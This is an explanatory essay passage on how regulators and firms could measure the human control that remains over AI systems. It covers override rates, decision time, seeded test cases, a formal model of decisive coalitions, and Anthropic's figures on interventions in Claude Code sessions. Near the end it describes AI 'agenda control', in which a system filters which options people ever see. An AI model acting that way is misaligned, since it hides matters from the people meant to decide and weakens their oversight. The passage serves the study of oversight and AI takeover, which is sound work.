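Regulators could also measure how much control people keep, rather than the AI system's properties. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, a June 2026 RAND interview, the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide a range of decisions they have delegated. He cares more about the trends than the level at any moment, because thousands of reasonable decisions to delegate can together leave no person really deciding anything.

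The firm could immediately start recording how many letters the clerk rejects, how long the clerk spends on each letter, and which kinds of complaint the software handles. None of this requires access to the model or a theory of its goals.

The override rate is hard to interpret on its own. If the clerk rejected 12% of letters in January and 2% in September, the letters may have improved or the clerk may have stopped reading them. Anthropic found that among its own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the program's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Among users in general, experienced users let the program run without approval more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Fewer overrides may therefore reflect better software, and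 users who give approval less often may be watching more closely.

The time a clerk takes to decide helps to distinguish between the explanations. A clerk who has gone from ninety seconds a letter to five is probably not reading them. The firm could also add some deliberately bad letters to the queue and count how many the clerk catches.

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) gives the approach a mathematical form. It examines the minimum size and the membership of decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a decision if all their members agree. For example, any three members of a five-person committee can settle a majority vote, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If AI systems replace two of the people, only one of the ten is still all human. If they replace a third, none is, and the three AI systems can settle any vote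 by themselves.

Moon and Boudreaux want policymakers to consider a different kind of threshold, a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions, for high-stakes fields such as military applications and critical infrastructure. If the minimum were one person in every decisive coalition, the committee could accept two AI members but not three. The unit is meaningful because anyone can count people, but a person who always votes with the AI members would still count toward the minimum.

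The count also misses what Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control, where an AI system has no vote but shapes which options people see. The firm's clerk can have unlimited time to read each letter and the power to reject any of them, and still never hear about a complaint the software filed as spam. To find out how often that happens, someone at the firm would have to read a random sample of the complaints that got no letter.
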